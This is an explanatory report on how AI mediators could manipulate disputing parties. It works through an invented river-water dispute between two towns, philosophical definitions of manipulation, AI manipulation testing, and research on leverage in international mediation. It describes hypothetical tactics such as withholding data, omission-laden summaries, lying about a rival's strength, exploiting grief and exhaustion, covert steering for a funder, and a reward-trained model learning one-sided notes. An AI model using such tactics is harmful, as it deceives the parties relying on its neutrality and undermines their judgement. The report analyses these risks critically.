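# AI Mediation and the Manipulation of Disputing Parties

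## What an AI mediator does and where it can influence a dispute

In mediation, a third party helps people, groups or states (the parties) settle a dispute but cannot impose a settlement. The mediator may be a lawyer, a trained volunteer, a diplomat or a foreign government. Mediators arrange the talks, ask questions, carry messages and sometimes suggest terms. Some now hand parts of this work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a few developers have built systems that do nearly all of it. An AI that can calm a furious exchange or find a compromise can also shift what the parties believe, or what they settle for, in ways neither side asked for.

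### How mediation works

In an invented case, two towns, Northbank and Southbank, face each other across the river that supplies their water. After two dry summers, the river no longer meets the needs of both. Northbank's council blames a new irrigation intake on the southern shore, and some councillors want to blockade the bridge that carries most of Southbank's trade. Southbank's mayor has promised to clear the bridge by force if they do. Before either side acts, the towns agree to talk through a mediator.

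The mediator could bring both delegations together in a joint session, so that each hears the other's complaint directly, or it could go back and forth between the towns, meeting each in a private session called a caucus. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, most of them in the United States. Small-claims and workplace cases usually ran in joint sessions, while divorce and business mediators more often kept the parties apart. Thirteen of the 21 used caucuses. In private, people will admit things they would not concede in front of someone they distrust, and the mediator can ask blunter questions, such as "Could you actually pay this?", which mediators call reality testing. Both depend on secrecy. Kim writes in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI in settlement, mediation* that high-stakes dispute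 resolution assumes "that the caucus room remains a vault".

What each town will accept depends on its fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose the river yields 100 units of water a day in summer and the towns are bargaining over the split. Northbank's council estimates that, given the costs and dangers of a blockade, the town would end up about as well off as with a settled share of 45 units, so it will refuse anything lower. Southbank estimates that enduring the blockade would be about as bad as living on 35 units, so it will let Northbank have up to 65. Every split that gives Northbank between 45 and 65 units is better for both towns than no deal. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. In general, if Northbank's minimum is *n* and Southbank's is *s*, a deal is possible when *n* + *s* is no more than 100, and Northbank's share can be anywhere from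 *n* to 100 − *s*.

The range depends on what the towns believe. The figure of 45 is the council's guess at what a blockade would achieve, and a mediator who convinces the council that the blockade would collapse within a week might lower it to 30, whether or not the prediction is true. Within the range, the towns want opposite things. Proposals of 48 and 62 units for Northbank would both leave each town better off than no deal, but choosing between them moves 14 units of water from one town to the other. A deal that benefits both sides therefore doesn't prove that the mediator was even-handed.

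Sometimes the parties can do better than splitting what they both want. In a common textbook example, two people quarrel over an orange until someone asks why they want it and learns that one needs the pulp and the other the rind. If Northbank mainly fears running out of drinking water in August, and Southbank needs irrigation water in May and June, a seasonal schedule could suit both better than any fixed share. To find such a schedule, the mediator has to learn what each town really needs. Much of this comes out in caucus, so a good mediator soon knows more about the dispute than either party does.

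An arbitrator, by contrast, hears both sides and issues a decision that usually binds them. AI has so far made little headway in arbitration. The American Arbitration Association runs an AI arbitration service, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quoted the association's chief executive as saying in February 2026 that the service had "officially one case on its docket". In public deliberation, people weigh reasons together before reaching a collective judgement, as a hundred residents might do in an assembly on the region's water plan. A facilitator summarises, asks questions and invites speakers, but leaves the outcome to the residents. Experiments on deliberating groups carry over to mediation only in part, because an assembly can outvote a dissenter, whereas a party to a mediation, such as Southbank, can walk out.

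### Seven points of influence

An AI mediator in this dispute would exchange messages with both councils, privately and in a shared channel. It could influence them by choosing what to pass on, rewording messages, calming anger, proposing terms, summarising, drafting the agreement and arguing for a view. It could do each of these in ways the towns would probably accept if they knew about them, or in ways they might well resent. Whether the ways they might resent count as manipulation depends on how the term is defined, which is disputed. Roughly, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

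An AI mediator can influence a dispute by choosing what to pass on. Northbank tells the AI in confidence that it would drop the blockade in return for a guaranteed August supply, and asks it not to share this for now. Keeping that confidence is ordinary mediation, and both towns agreed to it. But suppose Southbank's engineers send the AI measurements showing that their new intake draws far less than Northbank believes, and are happy for Northbank to see them. If the AI withholds the measurements because alarm about the intake keeps Northbank negotiating, it is doing something neither town agreed to.

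Rewording can remove information a party needs, though it looks harmless by comparison. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that she would like a "tone-meter" to catch a message like "screw you, you know you were supposed to pick up the kids" and offer a brief, friendly and firm version instead. The AI could similarly turn "You thieves have until Friday" into "Northbank needs an answer by Friday", with both towns knowing that it edits their messages. But if it sends "Northbank would welcome an early answer", it removes the deadline along with the insult, and Southbank will plan its weekend deliveries over a bridge that may be shut.

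When a party is angry, the timing of what the AI says matters as much as the wording. The AI might suggest an hour's break after a bad exchange and explain why. It might also infer from a councillor's messages that she is frightened and exhausted, comfort her, and present a poor offer while she still feels relieved. Anger can be a sound judgement that the other side has behaved badly, and a party who is soothed out of it may settle for less.

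Proposing terms is the most visible of the seven. The councils could argue with three possible schedules if each came with its reasons and its effect on both towns, but not with an opening figure of 48 units chosen to pull later offers down towards it. Psychologists call this pull anchoring, and it can happen without anyone intending it. One of the interviewed mediators described a case in which an AI suggested a settlement number, the parties stuck to it, and the talks stalled.

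A figure can influence even parties who have not seen it. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, a guide from Harvard Law School, describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the other side would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a number and got $275,000. He kept it to himself and asked the lawyers whether their clients would accept the hidden figure if the talks failed. They agreed, went back to bargaining, and settled at $270,000. Under this agreement, the parties would have had to accept ChatGPT's figure if the talks failed instead of continuing the dispute, which is closer to arbitration than to mediation. They knew about the arrangement and had consented to it, which makes it acceptable. However, this is a single anecdote, and a mediator who knows the number could unintentionally nudge the parties towards it.

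Summaries are harder to police because a slanted one need not contain anything false. The AI could send both councils the same list of issues and let them correct it before anyone relies on it. Or it could give three paragraphs to river-flow data and half a line to Southbank's historic right to the water. Slant can also arise without anyone intending it. Garcia Ayala and colleagues described an imaginary tool that displays each side's demands and the zone of possible agreement on a screen during the talks. They point out that if an obstructive lawyer makes an absurd demand, the tool plots it like everything else, which gives it the same standing as the parties' real needs.

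By the time anyone drafts the agreement, the parties are tired and believe that the argument is over. One divorce mediator said that complicated agreements can take as long as seven hours to write and resemble flowcharts, so people are glad to hand over the drafting. An AI drafter should turn the agreed terms into clauses and flag whatever the towns left open. It is questionable for the drafter to fill those gaps without telling them. For example, a clause that cuts each town's share in a drought "in proportion to past use" seems routine, but it favours whichever town has been using more.

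Last, the AI can argue. It might show both towns what has happened to similar blockades, cite its sources, and be honest about the uncertainty. Or it might tell Northbank that the blockade will almost certainly fail and tell Southbank that it will almost certainly hold. Each town would then accept less. If their minimums drop from 45 and 35 to 30 and 20, the range of possible deals grows from 20 units to 50, and a settlement becomes much easier to reach because the AI has misled both towns. There is demand for AI that assesses a party's chances. "AI can give reality-testing probability," one divorce mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues, adding that she could not do so herself.

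### What AI does in mediation now

According to the Program on Negotiation, most AI mediation in practice means software that assists a trained human mediator. The software searches documents, suggests questions and drafts possible offers, and the mediator decides what to use. Mediators seem to prefer this arrangement. Of the 21 mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, 16 were interested in an AI co-mediator that would support a session without taking it over, and eight wanted help drafting agreements.

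Adri is one of the few systems that mediate by themselves. The American company Dyspute.ai built it for small disputes, such as those over a withheld rental deposit. Its founder, Renee Jackson, explains in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that Adri interviews each party in a separate private chat and then immediately proposes a non-binding settlement. The parties vote on it, and each can see the other's vote but not the other's private feedback to Adri. They can then vote on revised proposals or make their own offers. Adri does not tell anyone how strong their case is. Mediation providers have asked for a score of case strength, but Jackson is wary of building one, partly because language models rate everybody's chances so optimistically.

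The first version ran with no human involved. Many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a person in the process, so the version that Dyspute.ai launched in January 2026 lets a human mediator see everything, including private chats. That person may be watching hundreds of cases, and Jackson advises them to leave the smooth ones alone and step in where a case stalls. A mediator who does this would notice a deadlock but would probably miss a lopsided proposal that both parties accepted at once, since that looks like a success on the dashboard.

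Researchers have also tested AI mediators working alone. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller. The mediator, either a language model or a human novice with the same instructions, could see both sides' stated preferences and decided when to intervene and what to say.

Courts mostly use AI for tasks peripheral to settlement. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) maps 45 AI and data tools in use or development in civil justice in England and Wales. Seven have had a public evaluation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. Singapore's courts have developed a tool that summarises case documents for small-claims magistrates and people without lawyers (Singapore Judiciary, *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation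 Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users*). Like any summariser, it can influence which parts of a case get emphasised, even though neither side would think of it as a mediator.

Some tools for family disputes work directly on the parties' messages. In *AI tools to support co-parent communication* (2025), the British charity Relate describes software it offers separated parents, which analyses their language and aims to reduce conflict. In its *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026), the Family Mediation Council calls human oversight critical and asks mediators to consider whether a tool could make them look biased. There are fewer examples from workplace mediation. The nine workplace mediators in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' sample mainly described tools they would like to have, and Jackson names the US agency that handles job discrimination complaints as a long-term target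 for Adri.

In peace processes, AI gathers and sorts information, and humans do the mediating. In 2020 the office of the UN envoy for Yemen used an AI platform to consult hundreds of civil society representatives, who answered anonymously, about a ceasefire and the political process. Peace organisations want to keep this division of labour. Digital Watch's *Peacebuilding and AI in focus at UNSSC webinar series* reports that a UN webinar series on AI and conflict prevention concluded that AI should support human judgement, not replace it. In its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*, the Finnish mediation organisation CMI also warns against treating AI outputs as neutral.

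### Advisers and neutrals

Much of the AI used in disputes today works for one party and makes no claim to neutrality. In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries prepared with AI support in Bonn, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). Far more often, people get advice from a general chatbot on their phone. Lawyers complain in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* that such advice gives clients unrealistic expectations and makes cases harder to settle. Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the English courts, fears the same in family cases. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and Byrom argues in a report that this could turn "good-faith litigants into intransigent ones" (summarised in Hilborne, 2026, *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*).

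That is influence too, and it may do a lot of damage, but Southbank can see that it is partisan. If Northbank's council announces that its own AI puts the town's fair share at 60 units, Southbank will discount the number as it would the opinion of Northbank's lawyer. It won't be on guard in this way against a system that both towns believe is neutral. They tell that system their secrets and give its suggestions extra weight because it seems to have no side. The same underlying model could serve as one town's own AI or as the mediator.

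An AI mediator can be neutral between the parties and still serve someone else's interests. Garcia Ayala and colleagues observe that an AI in a mediation has to put somebody's priorities first, and that these might be the priorities of, for example, the host institution or the client who pays. Suppose the regional government pays for the AI that mediates between Northbank and Southbank, and cares only about keeping the bridge open, not about who gets the water. A settlement that leaves Northbank with 45 units, the least Northbank would accept, suits the government as well as any other that keeps the bridge open.

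## How to tell manipulation from legitimate influence

Northbank and Southbank want their mediator to influence them, since one that changed nothing would be no help. But they need a way to tell the influence they asked for from the kind they would resent. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers people honest reasons they can examine and reject, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some philosophers define manipulation by its effect on people's reasoning, others treat it as trickery or as pressure, and a few think no definition will work. A developer who wants to forbid an AI mediator from manipulating people still has to pick a definition, and the leading ones would forbid different things.

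### Four test cases

Suppose the AI mediator in the river dispute does four things. Southbank's mayor writes, "Those liars can have 50 units and not a drop more." The AI tells Northbank that Southbank's final offer is 50 units and leaves out the insult. Neither town knows that the AI edits messages. Next, it sends both councils a summary of the talks. Everything in the summary is true, but it lists three points on which the towns agree and omits the two on which they are far apart, namely whose supply to cut first in a drought and who pays for a new river gauge.

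In a caucus, the AI then tells Northbank that Southbank could sit out a blockade for three months, although it has seen Southbank's figures, which show supplies for three weeks. Finally, just before the councils vote on a draft agreement, the AI brings up a fight on the bridge twenty years ago in which five people from the two towns died. It names the dead and asks how many more funerals the towns are prepared to hold.

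### What philosophers count as manipulation

Hardly any manipulation literally bypasses a person's reason, although that is a common idea of what manipulation is. Subliminal advertising would do so if it worked the way people imagine, with a hidden message making you buy a drink without any thought. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, guilt trips, exaggeration and emotional blackmail all leave their targets thinking, so none of them would count as manipulation if the idea were taken literally. The lie about Southbank's supplies wouldn't count either, since it works because Northbank's council thinks carefully about the three months.

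Under a looser definition, manipulation is any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's thinking. That includes the guilt trip, but also dressing up for a job interview and showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. Defenders could reply that fear of lung cancer is rational. They would then have to explain which emotional appeals are rational, and that is more or less the question they wanted the definition to answer.

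*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) distinguishes manipulation from legitimate influence by the direction in which the influencer tries to move a person's beliefs, desires and emotions. Noggle compares these to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on the matter at hand. A desire should fit what the person thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what is most important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings.

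The same method can therefore be manipulative or innocent. Describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is not manipulation. But suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up the layoffs she is worried about at work because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Jack is manipulating her, even though the layoffs are real.

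The settings that count are the ones the influencer thinks are right for the other person. Noggle models this on lying. Someone who sincerely says the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying, and likewise someone who sincerely tries to give you a mistaken attitude isn't manipulating you. In the account's most awkward cases, a racist who stirs up fears he shares does not manipulate his audience, and neither does an advertiser who believes the advertisement. Noggle accepts both results, and adds that the sincere racist may be doing something worse than manipulating.

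In mediation this is a serious gap. A mediator convinced that any settlement is better than any conflict will think the towns should feel whatever pushes them towards signing. By Noggle's test, it could play on their fears without manipulating them. Other philosophers judge influence by what is actually true or good for the person. That closes the gap, but it means a mediator could manipulate people through an honest mistake. Nagging and peer pressure are a separate difficulty, because they don't obviously give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that such pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, which he also counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince anyone.

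Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Manipulators typically exploit some weakness in how people decide, such as a bias or a moment of distress, and the influence is more worrying the more closely they tailor it to one person. But the only strict requirement is that the influence is hidden, which clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since both happen in the open.

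The best counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be secret are manipulations that everyone can see. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows one about a father who does not want his daughter to travel to New York. He hides nothing, but keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she eventually feels so guilty that she cancels. Defenders of the secrecy view reply that if the daughter could have resisted, she simply acted on a bad reason, and if she couldn't, her father coerced her. But most people would say he manipulated her, and this reply leaves little room for that judgment.

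Klenk has another objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about fathers. If manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices. The AI's one-sided note would be manipulative if Northbank's clerk missed the omissions but not if she spotted them, even though the AI did the same thing in both cases. People might also be tempted to deal with manipulative mediators by training clerks to be more alert. Counting failed attempts at secrecy as manipulation would solve this problem, but it would not account for the guilt trip.

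On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and does not care whether that method shows the person any reasons for it. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames this attitude from carelessness to indifference, since many manipulators plan with great care. Suppose a politician gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win elections, and would switch to scare stories if they worked better. Klenk's account makes her a manipulator, even though her arguments are sound and she hides no facts.

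A manipulator may be right about what the other person should do. An AI mediator could correctly judge that Northbank ought to settle and still manipulate the council if it chooses its words purely for their effect.

This account classes many kinds of influence as manipulation. A mediator who puts out biscuits because people bargain more generously when they have eaten would be manipulating them, since biscuits reveal no reasons for dividing a river one way or another. Klenk accepts that steering small children, or designing official forms so that people choose well, can also count as manipulation. He does not think manipulation is always wrong, and suspects that parents' manipulation of young children often isn't. Still, a label that covers both biscuits and lies is not much use to a council deciding whether to complain. Klenk also admits that the account could class too many generative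 AI systems as manipulative.

### The definition used in AI testing

Researchers who test AI models need a definition of manipulation they can turn into measurements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses one that El-Sayed and colleagues proposed in 2024. It defines persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the person's autonomy. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. The definition draws on several of the philosophical accounts and shares some of their problems. It requires manipulation to be intentional, and testers still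 have to decide when an appeal to feeling bypasses someone's reasoning.

Akbulut and colleagues draw a distinction that is more useful for mediation, between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by how someone was influenced, and by their definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is the damage that may follow, which depends on whether the manipulation worked and whether the change was bad for the person.

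The harm done by the lie about Southbank's supplies depends on how Northbank's council responds. If the council doesn't believe it, the lie causes only process harm. If the council believes it and accepts 46 units of water when it could have got 55, Northbank also suffers outcome harm, and Southbank gains nine units. But the council might believe the lie, call off a blockade that would have ended in bloodshed, and still get its 55 units. Northbank would then be better off, even though the mediator had deceived it.

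Akbulut and colleagues estimate process harm by counting how often a model uses manipulative cues. They estimate outcome harm by comparing how much beliefs and behaviour change in people who talk with the model and in people who only read information cards. Both measures are proxies for harm. People may change their minds because the model gave them good arguments, so the researchers call the second measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

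The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned, places manipulation among the risks from malicious use, alongside crime and cyberattacks. It discusses risks to human autonomy separately, as a risk to society as a whole. Malicious use is the right heading for a regional government that tells its AI to lie to Northbank, but it fits less well when an AI mediator has begun writing one-sided notes without anyone misusing it.

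### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each account to the four acts. The bypassing account appears in its looser version, since the literal one excludes nearly everything.

| Account | Softening the insult | Listing only agreements | Exaggerating Southbank's strength | Appealing to grief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Yes, if a false premise counts as non-rational | Yes |
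| Leading astray | Only if the mediator thinks the insult matters to Northbank's decision | Only if the mediator thinks the councils should be attending to the gaps | Yes | Only if the mediator wants grief to count for more than it thinks it should |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes, if the councils take the note for a full summary | Yes | No, unless the mediator hides its aim or method |
| Indifference to reasons | Only if the mediator chose the wording purely for its effect | Only if the mediator chose the points purely for their effect | Yes | Only if the mediator chose grief purely for its effect |
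| Google DeepMind's definition | Unclear: the edit is secret, but Northbank can reason as well as before | Yes, if the mediator means the note to mislead | Yes | Only if the mediator means to get round the councils' judgement |

The exaggeration is easy to classify as manipulation. The mediator makes a claim it knows is false and hides this from Northbank, and the claim gives Northbank no genuine reason to settle.

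The disagreement about the insult is over whether an influence is acceptable only if Northbank knows about it. The hidden-influence account counts the edit as manipulation because the council doesn't know about it. Noggle would ask whether the insult deserved the council's attention. If the mayor was only venting, removing "liars" spares Northbank anger that would have distracted it from the offer. But a mayor who really thinks the councillors are liars may not expect them to keep an agreement, and may not plan to keep one himself. Northbank would want to know that before signing. If the mediator sees this and cuts the word anyway, it is leading the council astray.

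Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, would probably count the softened insult as manipulation but not object to it. He thinks manipulation is a matter of degree, includes much of the tact that smooths over awkwardness between people, and is not typically bad. So part of the dispute about the insult is over what "manipulation" means. Telling both towns that the AI edits for tone would resolve most of the remaining dispute, provided the AI does not cut anything they need.

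Whether the note misleads depends on what its reader already knows. If the councils have argued about droughts for six weeks, they don't need reminding, and a list of agreements may correct an impression that the talks are going nowhere. But the note seriously misleads a councillor who missed those meetings and relies on it. Noggle's account covers deliberate omissions of this kind. One of his examples is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads such as large salaries. The bypassing account has trouble here because the note contains only facts, which people are supposed to reason with.

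Every summary leaves something out, so a mediator cannot avoid influencing its readers, but that does not excuse choosing the note's omissions to suit a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar excuse with the example of a man on a packed underground train on his way to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

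The accounts differ over whether grief, or any emotion, belongs in a decision. The looser bypassing account makes any appeal to feeling suspect, while the hidden-influence account allows appeals that people can see for what they are. Noggle's approach seems better than either, because it makes the answer depend on which decision the grief is used to influence. The deaths of five people on that bridge are an excellent reason not to blockade it again, but no reason to accept 48 units instead of 55. The same speech about them could be fair before a vote on a truce and manipulative before a vote on the water. If the draft covers both, as it may well, the mediator could ask for a separate vote on each.

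Assessing an AI mediator may not require choosing among these accounts. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that led people to call an influence manipulative and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Northbank could complain that the mediator hid its editing, or that it used the dead to promote a water quota, without first defining manipulation.

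It also helps to ask whether something is manipulation separately from whether it is wrong. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study of chatbots that give everyday advice. They first look for hidden aims, exploited weaknesses and tailoring to the individual, and then ask separately whether the aim was good or bad for the user. Under this scheme, an AI with a hidden aim that helps people, such as keeping two towns from fighting, could still be manipulating them.

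### Why truth and disclosure are not enough

Requiring the mediator to say only true things is not enough to prevent manipulation, because true statements can mislead. Suppose the AI tells Northbank that Southbank has won every lawsuit over the river, without mentioning that there has been only one, decided on a missed deadline. Noggle notes that Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, often uses red herrings and insinuations, and gets Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful without having to say so outright. Wording can also shift a choice when nothing is left out. Some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have an operation when they are told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when they are told it has a 10 per cent death rate. An AI could take advantage of this, without saying anything false, by always describing a draft as keeping 90 per cent of Northbank's current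 water and never as losing 10 per cent.

Disclosure is not a reliable test either, because influence can be manipulative even when the mediator discloses it. Disclosure would resolve most of the problem with the softened insult, and a party that knows about a tactic can prepare for it or object. But some tactics work even on people who see them coming. Klenk retells a case in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret of wanting her to relapse. In a bad week, she does, even though she knows exactly what her rival is doing.

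An AI mediator could similarly tell an exhausted councillor that it will message her every hour through the night until she answers, because tired people make concessions. By three in the morning, she may agree to something she would have rejected at noon. Full disclosure does not make this acceptable, because the tactic depends on wearing down her judgement and she has no way to stop it.

Weaker forms of disclosure protect people even less. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) argues that telling people they are talking to an AI does not stop them from forming an emotional bond with it, and cites evidence that such labels can even deepen their trust. A notice saying "You are talking to an AI mediator" would not tell Northbank how the mediator chooses what to leave out. Whether the towns could properly agree to such methods in advance is a separate question about consent.

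### Can an AI manipulate without intending to?

So far the mediator has had aims and opinions, as a human would. An AI may have neither. Suppose a company trains one on thousands of past disputes and rewards it whenever the parties sign. Notes that list only agreements happen to produce more signatures, so the AI learns to write them. Nobody at the company asked for this or noticed it. Has anyone manipulated Northbank?

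On Noggle's 1996 account, this is probably not manipulation, because manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone astray and it is hard to find anyone here who made one. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require that someone intended to hide the influence. Requiring intent seems too generous to the company, and some philosophers think it is too strict about people as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and that is plausibly their purpose, although Joan has never consciously intended it. If Joan can manipulate her relatives, then manipulation does not need a conscious plan.

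Klenk identifies manipulation by the function of an influence rather than the intention behind it. Many websites make it easy to start a subscription and very hard to cancel one. The design exists because it keeps customers paying, whether or not any designer meant to trap them. Similarly, the AI writes its one-sided notes because they produce signatures, not because they show the councils their reasons, so on this account the notes are manipulative. Other philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Another option is to hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care, which at least identifies someone who can fix the problem.

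Sometimes the intention is easy to find because someone wrote it into the model's instructions. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. If the regional government instructs its mediator to get the bridge open by any means and keep quiet about it, the government has supplied the intention, regardless of what happens inside the model.

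For Northbank, the note is equally one-sided whether anyone planned it or not. This report uses "steering" to mean a systematic push on people's beliefs or on the outcome, intended or not. Steering is covert if someone intends the push and keeps its aim or method from the people affected. Both mediators steer the towns, but only the government's does so covertly. The difference matters for deciding whom to blame, but both towns would want the steering to stop in either case.

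Noggle thought manipulation was so hard to prove in other people that the best defence was to get everyone to examine their own intentions. Developers can't rely on a language model to do this. Klenk suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if the aim had been to show people their reasons. In the river dispute, someone could give a second AI the same record of the talks and ask only for an accurate account of where the towns stand. If that account includes the quarrel over droughts and the mediator's note does not, the mediator's developer should explain the omission.

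## How human mediators apply pressure, and whether the agreements last

Human mediators have always steered parties, and some have been able to use troops, aid money and threats. Political scientists have compared the results across hundreds of international crises, which gives a rough idea of what pressure achieves and what problems it causes later. An AI mediating between Northbank and Southbank, however, would have to apply pressure mostly through words.

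### Three roles for a mediator

Zartman and Touval's *International Mediation* (1985) draws on eight case studies to describe three roles a mediating state can play. As a communicator, the state carries messages between enemies who dare not contact each other directly. Zartman and Touval think tactful wording matters as much as accuracy in this role but must not interfere with it. By that standard, the AI could cut "liars" from the mayor's message but could not make the offer less clear.

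A mediator acting as a formulator suggests solutions that the parties are too entrenched to think of. In 1975 Algeria helped Iran and Iraq reach a deal in which Iraq accepted the river boundary that Iran wanted and Iran stopped supporting Kurdish separatists in Iraq.

Zartman and Touval call a mediator a manipulator when it uses its own position and resources to move the parties towards an agreement, sometimes the one it prefers. A government that openly offers both sides aid for signing fits this definition, so the term does not imply deceit, and "leverage" is a clearer name for what the mediator does.

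A mediator's leverage comes from the parties' need for a way out that only the mediator can provide, its ability to tilt the balance between them, or its ability to give or withhold something they want. At Tashkent in 1966, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin exploited the parties' need by threatening to call off his mediation between India and Pakistan. During the long negotiations over white-ruled Rhodesia, Britain's Lord Carrington threatened to back one side, and the American secretary of state Henry Kissinger offered the white settlers economic aid.

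These forms of pressure have limits. Threats cause resentment, a mediator that suspends its ties with a party loses influence over it, and a mediator can't promise one side more than the other will deliver. In the eight cases, leverage came mostly from the parties' need for a settlement, and Zartman and Touval conclude that the mediator's main job is to persuade them that they need one. An AI could do that without an army. It manufactures this need when it tells Northbank that Southbank could withstand a blockade for three months.

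States often accept mediators they know to be partial. Pakistan let the Soviet Union mediate although Moscow was close to India, because it thought Moscow could bring India to an agreement. The United States accepted Algeria as a go-between in the Iran hostage crisis because the Algerians could reach people around Ayatollah Khomeini. These governments knew whom they were dealing with, whereas Northbank may not know who pays for its AI mediator or what the payer wants. But human mediators sometimes hide their leverage too. Zartman and Touval advise mediators to tilt towards a party without seeming to take sides, and to present side payments so that they do not appear to buy consent, "which is what they do".

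### Facilitative and evaluative mediation

A mediator in a rent or divorce case has no aid to offer, and applies much of the pressure by giving opinions about what a judge would do. In the mid-1990s the American law professor Leonard Riskin popularised a distinction between facilitative mediators, who help the parties work out their own view of the dispute, and evaluative mediators, who tell the parties what they think of it. A facilitative mediator might ask Northbank's council what it would do if it lost in court. An evaluative mediator would tell the council that a court would probably award it 50 units of water, and might recommend settling for that.

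The best argument for evaluation is that people cannot make an informed decision without knowing roughly what their alternative is worth. Someone without a lawyer may have no other way to find out, and someone with a lawyer may have heard only an optimistic estimate. Opponents reply that the mediator has seen only a few hours of a case that a court might study for weeks, yet the parties will treat the estimate as authoritative because the mediator is neutral. An estimate of 50 also becomes an anchor, which hurts Northbank even if it needs the water more than Southbank does.

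In practice the styles overlap. A party who hears an experienced mediator ask "What if the judge believes their engineer?" will reasonably take the question as a hint. Coben and Love (2010) note in *Trick or Treat* that a mediator who cares only about settlement may call for offers early and hold more caucuses than one who wants the parties to understand each other.

### What leverage achieves

The best-known comparison of mediation styles in international crises is *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, by Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006). They used the International Crisis Behavior project's records of crises between 1918 and 2001 and sorted mediation into facilitation, formulation and manipulation, which roughly match the three roles. For each style, they examined whether the parties signed a formal agreement, whether the mediation helped to calm the crisis, and whether tension fell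 for good.

Leverage had the strongest effect on reaching a formal agreement and on calming the crisis, while facilitation did the most to produce a lasting reduction in tension. The researchers recommend a balance of styles, but a mediator who has to choose may face a trade-off between reaching an agreement now and keeping the peace later. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that mediated crises more often involved compromise.

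These conclusions rest on few cases. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006), a dissertation that uses the same project's data, covers 436 cases, of which 131 had mediation and only 44 had mediation with leverage. The definition of leverage also matters. Beardsley reproduces a list of mediators' tactics that includes "supply and filter information" under manipulation, alongside threats of punishment. In the dissertation's second data set, however, a mediation counts as manipulative if it involved such things as coercion, military intervention, observers or aid. Such results provide little evidence about whether a mediator who misleads people gets more agreements, or worse ones.

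### The trouble with comparing crises

Nobody assigns mediators to crises at random, which can distort the results in either direction. Enemies may accept a mediator because they are already close to peace. Many people credit President Carter's mediation at Camp David in 1978 with ending the conflict between Egypt and Israel. Beardsley points out that the two countries had by then learned from five wars how much fighting harmed them, and that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already made his extraordinary visit to Jerusalem. Carter may have helped a great deal, but both governments wanted an agreement.

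The opposite bias arises when powerful mediators get the harder cases. Their methods then look less effective than they are, because hard cases fail more often. Some parties also accept mediation in bad faith. A losing army may agree to talks only because the ceasefire gives it time to regroup. If it then attacks again, the mediator's style may have had nothing to do with the agreement's failure.

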